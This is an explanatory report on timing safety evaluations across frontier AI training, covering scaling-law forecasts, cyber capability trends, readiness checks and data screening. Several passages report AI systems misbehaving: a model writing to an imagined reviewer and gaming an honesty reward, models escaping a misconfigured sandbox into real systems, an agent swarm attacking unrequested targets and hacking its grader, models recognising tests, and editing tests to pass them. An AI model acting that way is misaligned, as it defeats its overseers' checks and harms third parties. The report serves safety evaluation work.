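# Sequencing safety evaluations before and after training a frontier AI model

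## How a frontier model is trained and when it can be judged

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google, run safety evaluations, which are tests and reviews meant to establish whether a model could contribute to serious harm. These harms include cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that act against the intentions of the people running them.

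Manufacturers test cars, toys and medicines for safety before selling them, because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay from an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues that this approach suits AI badly because someone may steal a model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may take harmful actions of its own before its release. Developers therefore have to decide whether to assess a model before, during or after training. An assessment before training is a forecast, and although developers can take measurements from a finished model, by then they have already taken some of the risk.

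### From the plan to the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and notes that they often overlap. For planning when to run evaluations, it is more useful to divide the process by the decisions a developer has to make. The stages are then planning, small trial runs, pre-training, post-training, internal deployment and public release.

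During planning, the developer decides how large the model will be, how much computation to use and what data to train it on. The model does not exist yet, but an evaluator can examine these plans, the data, the company's security and its earlier models. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices compiled for an international summit, recommends testing predecessor or comparable models at this point to learn how dangerous abilities grow with size. Developers can also filter examples of dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They then decide whether to start training, and with which design. Postponing leaves expensive chips idle or on other work and gives competitors time to catch up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged this competitive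 disadvantage.

Next, the developer does small trial runs, training much smaller models on a similar recipe and measuring how their error falls as size, data and computation grow. A scaling law, a formula fitted to these measurements, predicts the full-size model's error. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy proposal, suggested that developers might also discover scaling laws for dangerous abilities and use them to avoid models likely to have those abilities, but nobody had a method for this in 2023. Abandoning a trial run costs little, and the small models are unlikely to be dangerous.

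Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet an assistant. During this stage the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and evaluators can test each of them. The UK government proposed fixing some of these test points in advance, partly to find out where the predictions made before training had been wrong. The decision at each checkpoint is whether to continue, adjust or stop training.

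Pausing a training run delays it but preserves the checkpoint, while abandoning the run wastes the computation already spent. METR points out in a footnote that stopping training does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model) still exist and a thief can still copy them. By contrast, ending internal use of a model ends the risks from that use, and withdrawing a model from the public stops outsiders from misusing it through the company's service. A developer could delete the weights, but it would lose its whole investment, and deletion would not help if a thief already had a copy.

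Post-training is the later part of training, which shapes how the model acts and adds skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. Developers typically alternate between training and testing during post-training until the results meet their specifications. The evaluator now has a model that follows instructions and can use tools, as well as records of what it did during training. A developer that dislikes what it finds can often return to an earlier checkpoint. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in February 2026 with a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to pile up caveats to collect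 a reward intended for honesty. The company discarded three days of reinforcement learning, changed the training tasks and resumed from a point before the model had learned these habits. The loss was small compared with months of pre-training because someone noticed the problem early.

An evaluation of a base model does not carry over to the post-trained model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), for example, measures safety right after pre-training, again after instruction tuning that includes examples of refusals, and again after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which has no safety purpose. The gap between base models and finished models is probably widening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use,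 whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

Internal deployment means using the model inside the company that built it, often before the public knows it exists. Staff may use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The evaluator can now study the model's real work as well as tests, and the developer has to decide who may use the model, for which tasks, and with what access to the company's systems. The developer can withdraw access quickly, but this does not undo what the model has already done, such as code it has written into other systems. METR therefore asks for, at a minimum, tests of dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

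At public release, the developer usually offers the model as part of a system that includes filters and other software. If users can reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can add restrictions or withdraw it, though this disrupts its customers. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* therefore advises trying small or reversible forms of deployment before large or irreversible ones. Evaluation continues after release because a major update or a new tool can make an earlier result obsolete.

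### Two meanings of "before training"

The phrase "before training" causes a good deal of confusion, because it can refer to two quite different moments.

Before pre-training, the new model does not exist, so any judgement about it has to be based on its predecessors, trial runs, and the state of the developer's precautions. Anthropic was at this stage in November 2026, when it decided to put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

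Before a reinforcement learning run, by contrast, the developer has a model to test. It has been through pre-training and perhaps earlier rounds of reinforcement learning, so the unknown is how the next run will change it. The developer can also inspect the tasks and scoring rules that the run will use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it carried out smaller ones and observed how the models behaved.

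Headlines tend to use "training" for both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) is about a pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. Specialist literature is not always clearer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of what outside assessors could do from inside AI companies, counts reviews of training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, among Anthropic's "pretraining evaluations". These reviews take place before a stage of training, but the model may have finished pre-training long ago. The difference matters because it is reasonable to ask for direct tests of the model's behaviour before a large reinforcement learning run, but not before pre-training, when such tests are impossible.

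### Four questions about one model

Asking whether a frontier model is safe involves at least four questions, and a developer cannot answer them all at the same time or by the same method.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone is trying to get the most out of it. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and fine-tuning to bring out the model's full ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places these tests after instruction tuning and before the developer adds safety guardrails in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. This timing makes sense because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could have answered. The Forum also wants each test to assume a particular adversary, such as a thief who has the weights but lacks the computing power to fine-tune them much, rather than one with unlimited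 resources.

Propensity evaluations test what a model tends to do, looking for conduct such as deception or disregard of limits. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, drew an early distinction between "dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations", its term for propensity evaluations. A model can have a dangerous capability or the propensity to use it without having both. For example, one model may be able to break into a computer network but reliably decline to, while a weaker model may try and fail.

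To test whether the safeguards hold, the evaluator attacks the refusals, filters and other protections that keep users from accessing a dangerous ability. These tests can't be conclusive until the product is final. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating them whenever the developer fine-tunes the model further, changes the protections, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system.

A developer's ability to contain a model depends on how well it guards the weights, whether its sandboxes (isolated computing environments) are sealed, and whether its monitoring would catch misbehavior in time for someone to stop it. The developer can examine much of this before the new model exists, for example by having a current model try to break out of the sandbox, but the new model may be better at escaping.

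Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show how the questions differ. Outside testers ran Claude models without the usual safeguards to measure what they could do in cybersecurity. Containment failed because a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic attributes this partly to recklessness and motivated reasoning, which are matters of propensity. Better sandboxes would have prevented the damage, but, as Anthropic observes, containment does not address why a model acted as it did.

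Therefore, no single date suits all four questions. Developers can and should evaluate containment first, because they need it as soon as there is anything to contain. They can roughly forecast capability before training and measure it better with each checkpoint. Propensity is hard to assess until post-training has begun to shape the model's behavior, and the evaluation of safeguards comes last.

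### What a developer gains and loses by waiting

The table shows that a developer can prevent more harm by deciding earlier not to proceed, but it has to base that decision on weaker evidence.

| Stage | What there is to examine | Decision still open | Harm that a "no" can prevent | Evidence about the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans, data, company security, earlier models | Whether to start, and with what design | All harm from the new model | Forecast only |
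| Small trial runs | Small models on a similar recipe | Whether to train at full size | All harm from the full-size model | Forecast based on measurements |
| Pre-training | Checkpoints, then the base model | Continue, adjust or stop | Harm from later training, use and release; theft remains possible | Direct tests of an unfinished model |
| Post-training | Successive trained versions, records of their behaviour | Continue, roll back or stop | Harm from further training, internal use and release | Direct tests of a model that is still changing |
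| Internal deployment | The finished model, records of staff use | Who may use it, and whether to release it | Harm from wider use and release | Direct tests and limited real use |
| Public release | The complete system, public use | Restrict or withdraw, unless the weights are public | Further harm only | Broadest, but late |

Progress is less steady than the last column suggests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model stated that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a late propensity evaluation can be less informative than an earlier one, even though the model is closer to its final form. Tests before release also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem the *International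 AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap".

Some researchers propose a separate safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough) for pre-training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that dividing the argument by stage separates steps that depend on one another. It draws a comparison with aerospace engineering, where testing what a bird strike does to a propeller is one step in a safety argument that accompanies the whole development process. This is a fair objection to any scheme in which a model passes one stage and the next team starts afresh. It is a less persuasive reason to make only one judgement, since a developer commits its money, and exposes others to risk, at several different times.

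### From responsible scaling to training pauses

The idea of tying a model's development to the results of safety tests took shape in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for tests of dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training, and the first company policy of this kind appeared in September. In October, the UK government described "responsible capability scaling", under which a company sets risk thresholds in advance and prepares to pause if it reaches one without the agreed protections. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. By December 2025, twelve had done so, and eight of the twelve policies included conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control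 them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Pauses followed later that year, at OpenAI in August and September and at Anthropic in November.

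## Forecasting a model's abilities before training

Before training a model, a developer can forecast its abilities by extrapolating from its own small trial runs or from the trend in existing models. With either method, the model's average error is fairly easy to predict, but a particular ability, such as breaking into a computer network, is much harder to predict.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of zero would mean that the model had given every correct token a probability of 1.

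The simplest scaling law relates the loss to the computation that goes into training:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with an amount of computation C. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much computation the developer uses, because nobody could predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks as C grows. The developer fits E, A and α to the losses of its trial runs, then uses the formula to predict the full-size model's loss from its planned computation.

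Under such a law, the reducible loss falls slowly but steadily. If α is 0.05 and the reducible loss is 1.0 in the largest trial run, a thousandfold increase in computation lowers it to 1,000^(−0.05), or about 0.71. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly a millionfold increase, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2^20.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a common longer version, which has separate terms for N, the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D, the amount of data:

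L(N, D) = E + B/N^β + G/D^γ

Computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so dividing a fixed budget optimally between them gives the simple law again, with α = βγ/(β + γ). For example, if β and γ are both 0.1, α is 0.05.

Lourie and colleagues investigated why other researchers had found these laws unreliable in small models. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million, which is still tiny by frontier standards. The main problem was hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step may move the weights. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate with 256. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings, so a developer that tunes its trial runs carelessly may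 miss a real pattern. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale, because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Even after tuning, forecasts become less reliable the further they extend beyond the trial runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to independent samples of small runs. The curves agreed near the data and spread apart further out, largely because the estimates of E varied so much. In an invented example, one fit has E at 2.0, the reducible loss at 1.0 and α at 0.05, while another has E at 1.5, the reducible loss at 1.5 and α at one-thirtieth. At ten times the computation, the two predictions differ by only about 0.002, which would be hard to detect in noisy runs. At a thousand times they differ by 0.016, and at a million times by 0.055. A developer can reduce this error by including larger trial runs, but these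 cost more and are closer in scale to the model it is trying to assess in advance.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

A developer could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. The loss is an average over a huge variety of text, so it doesn't measure whether the model can get most of the steps right in the long sequence an attack requires.

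Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then the chance of success per step raised to the twentieth power.

| Success per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

When the model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 97%, the task goes from something it usually fails to something it usually completes. At 80% per step, an evaluator who makes fifty attempts will more likely than not see no successes, and may conclude that the model has no ability at all.

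On real tasks, a model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than this calculation predicts, and one that misunderstands the task from the start may fail however good it is at the individual steps. But the basic point holds for any task that needs many things to go right. A forecaster who can measure success per step in small models may therefore be able to predict the improvement, even when none of those models has ever finished the task.

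### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public attempt at such forecasts. OpenAI fitted a law of the same form as the one above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The law very accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming skill, measured by its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law, which it extrapolated to GPT-4 from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The 20-step example suggests why a logarithm helps. The logarithm of the chance of finishing is 20 times the logarithm of the chance per step, so a quantity that rises sharply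 on an ordinary graph rises gradually on a logarithmic scale.

The logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method therefore could not predict performance on the hardest problems, where a new ability would be most likely to appear.

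Some trends also changed direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. Anyone extending the earlier results would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

A forecast can help a developer decide whether to start training only if it is made beforehand. OpenAI predicted the loss shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and recorded its HumanEval predictions before training ended. Neither forecast informed the decision to begin, though in principle OpenAI could have made both before the run. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

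### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 several researchers argued that some abilities could not be forecast from small models, even in principle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects three examples of abilities that improved abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with less than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion managed 8% and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. On a broad multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters and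 60% at 280 billion. A group of Google models solved 6% of programming problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The paper compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. A model's loss is also an average, and any one task is a tiny part of it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. If the loss per token is L, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−L), and its chance of getting n tokens right in a row is about e^(−nL). A smooth fall in L then produces a sharp rise in the share of answers that are exactly right, as in the 20-step task. If we treat each answer in the addition results above as three independent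 digits, the implied accuracy per digit is under 22% for the small models, 43% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. Measured per digit, the improvement is still large but less abrupt.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on four models in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they used larger test sets, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers, which earlier tests had been too small to show. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks on which others had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of these reports relied on one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

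This is strong evidence that many of the reported jumps were less mysterious than they looked, but it does not show that a developer could have predicted them. Schaeffer and colleagues already had the large models' results when they redrew the curves, whereas a forecaster has to choose the right measure without them. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate for dangerous abilities, because an attack that is 90% complete may do no harm. The per-step measure can show a dangerous ability approaching, but the harm may still arrive suddenly.

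Other researchers argue that some jumps are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model needs a minimum number of layers (successive processing stages) to solve at a given difficulty. Changing the scoring rule would not help a model with too few layers. This one artificial task shows that such thresholds can exist, but not how common they are. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores and instead uses continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, several of which jumped at the same point.

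A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous scoring removes some jumps and leaves others. In one that remains, researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, and the results can fall into two clusters, with some runs acquiring the ability and others not. The average over many runs may still rise smoothly with model size, and a forecaster might predict it well. But a developer that can afford only one full-size run does not know which cluster that run will fall into.

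### How often the trends hold

Schaeffer returned to the question a year later with a different group, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and traced the calculation from the probability a model gave to the correct answer to the final score.

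On a benchmark of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer correlated strongly with computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Comparing the correct answer only with the wrong answers on offer reduced that share to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to other words. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. It is better at predicting the correct answer but now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, one would have to forecast both probabilities for each question. Scores were hardly more predictable with partial credit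 under the Brier score, a continuous measure that had smoothed out jumps in the 2023 work. The remedy that worked for arithmetic therefore does little for multiple-choice tests, which developers also use to measure knowledge relevant to weapons.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed an earlier study of 46 tasks to count how often simple trends hold. Once they transformed the loss in a standard way, performance followed a straight line on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

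The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found that small differences in method could change the results. When they compared two studies with ten tasks in common, one test of common sense showed an irregular pattern in the first study and a clean trend in the second. A reading test seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because the models were too similar. In another comparison, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a conversational task. A developer therefore has to check that a trend holds for its own models and for the ability it is worried about.

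The training data seem to matter most. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This doesn't hold when the data change. They conclude that small experiments are good for comparing model designs but limited in predicting the effects of changing the data. This is a problem for safety forecasts because developers often change the data, sometimes for safety reasons, such as to filter out dangerous material.

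### Forecasting from models that already exist

The alternative is to skip the trial runs and study released models. Observational scaling laws are based on patterns in the benchmark scores of many models from different developers. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of this method. The researchers who developed it found that a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A forecaster can therefore predict this general factor first, then use it to predict the score on a specific test.

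This method needs no expensive training, but it cannot place a new model family on the scale until someone has tested models from that family on several benchmarks. This seriously limits its use for judging a model in advance. Within an existing family, forecasters can also predict abilities from computation alone, but this ignores improvements in algorithms and so tends to underestimate later models.

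Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast how well the best agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, would perform. They compared six methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict the general factor, then used that to predict the benchmark score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Predicting the score directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points. For their forecasts, they used the second-best method, which had an error of 9.5 points. It replaces the general factor with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. These ratings were available for nearly all leading models. Some of the comparisons tested predictions only about two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts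 of a year or more.

The forecasts also depended heavily on elicitation. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best public system built on the same model solved 62%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54% with little elicitation and 87% with a lot.

Their cybersecurity forecast is more relevant here and can be compared with later events. It used Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. In February 2025 the researchers predicted that well-elicited agents would score 66% in January 2026. They expected scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which "essentially saturates" Cybench, according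 to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This was about eight months before the central estimate and at the early edge of the interval.

One early result does not discredit the method, and the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic did not release this model to the public. But Pimpale and colleagues had thought a result well after the forecast date more likely than one equally far ahead of it. They had also explained why their forecast might be too cautious. Their data came mostly from models that had improved through larger pre-training runs, and OpenAI had just shown with o1 that models could also improve by being trained to reason at length and using more computation on each answer. They could not estimate the size of those gains from the earlier trend.

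The forecasts' intervals could also be too wide to be of much practical use. One forecast was that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, around December 2026, but its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

Government forecasters had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months for this task length. Three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by nearly 3 and the second by nearly 6. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

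AISI does not present its curve as a prediction, and gives good reasons for caution. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the institute limited how much text the models could process per task. A perfect score can show that a model is above a certain level, but not how far above. AISI also found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the one it tested first, completing both of the institute's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had finished before. A forecast that is correct for one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the version the developer eventually uses.

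Epoch AI, a research group, made the most careful attempt to measure the size of the jump. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Someone relying on the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's abilities in about November 2026, but they arrived in April.

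This finding applies mainly to exploitation, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. After 21 large organisations gained access to it, the number of serious flaws they reported rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried the new model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A forecast about "cyber ability" could therefore have been roughly right about finding flaws but badly wrong about exploiting them.

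Whether the jump was a real break in the trend depends on what the forecaster knew. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that it was not, once one accounts for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models bigger. He thinks this renewed growth broke the pattern. If he is right, outsiders who predict from release dates are at a particular disadvantage, because they do not know how large the next model will be. The developer does know and could have included the planned increase in its forecast, though it would still have faced all the difficulties of predicting abilities from loss.

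### Using a forecast to make decisions

A forecast is most reliable for a model that will be no better than existing ones. If a developer plans to train a smaller model on familiar data, and expects its loss to be no lower than that of a model it has already assessed, the developer has good reason to expect no new abilities from pre-training. Post-training could still add some. This argument seldom applies to a frontier model.

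For frontier models, a forecast is more useful for deciding when to test and prepare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists planned increases in model size and early signs of an approaching ability among the factors that affect when a developer should test. A developer planning an unusually large increase can schedule more tests and build its safeguards sooner. Past forecasting errors can help it decide how much sooner. If, for example, the trend puts a dangerous level of hacking skill twelve months away, but the next model is as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview was, that level is five months away. If the model's lead is at the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, it already has that level of skill.

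A reassuring forecast does not justify skipping further tests. On the most demanding tasks, small models usually all score zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. Forecasts also cover only abilities that someone has thought to measure.

All of these methods forecast a model's abilities but not its propensities, because neither the loss nor a benchmark score contains information about how the model will tend to behave. Trial runs may not supply it either, because, as Ganguli and colleagues warned, harmful behaviour in small models may not accurately reflect what happens in larger ones. Researchers can estimate how often a model will fail in rare cases, but only after training it.

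## Judging whether a developer is ready to start a training run

A developer that cannot predict what a new model will do can still check whether it is prepared for a bad surprise. Evaluators can directly test the training data, the computers that will store the weights, and the systems that will monitor the run, since all of these should exist before the run begins.

### What evaluators can inspect

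Before pre-training, the developer can search the data for dangerous knowledge and errors. Before reinforcement learning, it can examine the tasks and the graders, which are the programs or models that score each attempt. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a faulty grader can do a lot of damage. If a programming task gives full marks whenever the code passes its tests, and the model can edit those tests, training may teach the model to edit tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Evaluators can look for these loopholes by having an existing model attempt the tasks and examining how it earned its best scores, though a more capable model may find loopholes that this one missed.

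The defences around the weights have to be ready before the run starts, because a thief can copy a checkpoint as soon as the developer saves it. Evaluators can test them by reviewing who has access and hiring specialists to attempt a theft. However, defences that stop a dishonest employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

Evaluators can check some containment measures by timing them. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline of its protections from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The report also says the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Evaluators could check that figure in a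 drill with an existing model. They should start the clock at the model's first suspicious act, because someone has to notice it and give the order, which may take much longer than 35 seconds.

Monitoring is harder to test in advance because it depends partly on the new model. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that this reasoning became less useful for monitoring in OpenAI's Astra-class models. A developer that had approved its monitors based on how they worked with earlier models would have been too confident in them.

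A developer can also learn about its training methods from earlier models trained in similar ways. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. A developer that plans to reuse the same kinds of tasks and graders has good reason to wait until it knows what caused this behaviour. A clean record is less informative, because the next model may be able to do things that the last one couldn't, or may be better at hiding what it does.

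### Screening data for hidden effects

Reading the data will not reveal every problem in it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments on subliminal learning, in which models fine-tuned on data as innocuous as number sequences picked up a preference for a particular animal or politician. They built similar datasets to favour pandas, New York City, the UK and Ronald Reagan, and had both people and language models remove anything that seemed related to the preference. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, which they asked to judge the data, then found anything suspicious.

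Their method tries to predict the effect of such data without training on it. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text at each layer of the network. The researchers run all n training examples through the model as it is before fine-tuning, and average the hidden states at the last token of each example. For layer l, this gives

h(l) = (h₁(l) + h₂(l) + … + hₙ(l)) / n

They then put test questions to the same model, and add this average to its internal activations, a(l), while it answers:

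a′(l) = a(l) + α·h(l)

The number α sets the strength of the push. The average captures what the examples have in common, including patterns too faint for a reader to notice, and adding it roughly imitates the effect of fine-tuning on the data. The prediction is the share of answers that are biased or unsafe. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this method took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

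To test the method on safety, the researchers measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to attack-style prompts. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40.75%.

| Fine-tuning data | Predicted unsafe rate | Actual unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure computer code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
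| Insecure computer code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe, but it was less accurate about how much. For the instructions that never mentioned safety, it predicted a rise of 11 percentage points, and the actual rise was 4. It also rated both sets of instructions as more dangerous than both sets of code, when they turned out to be less dangerous. A developer using these predictions to choose between instructions and code would have chosen the more dangerous data.

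Predicting the correct direction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result". For the two sets of instructions, they list the unsafe rate at several strengths, and the figure they chose is the highest in that range. The model is unchanged at α = 0, so always picking the highest figure can never predict a fall in the rate. Predictions at α = 1 would have been closer, at 43.25% and 46.90%, but a developer screening new data wouldn't know which value of α to trust.

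For the instructions that included safety topics, subtracting the average (α = −1) raised the unsafe rate to 46%, more than adding it did. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of what the data contain. However, adding random numbers lowered the rate to about 36%, which is evidence against that explanation.

The results for preferences were mixed too. Wang and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning would raise how often the model named the panda as its favourite animal from 13.4% to 25.8%, and it rose to 30%. Their prediction for the UK was also close. For Reagan they predicted a rise from 9.4% to 22%, but the figure rose to 98.4%. For New York City they predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but the figure fell to 3.4%. They left explaining this for future work.

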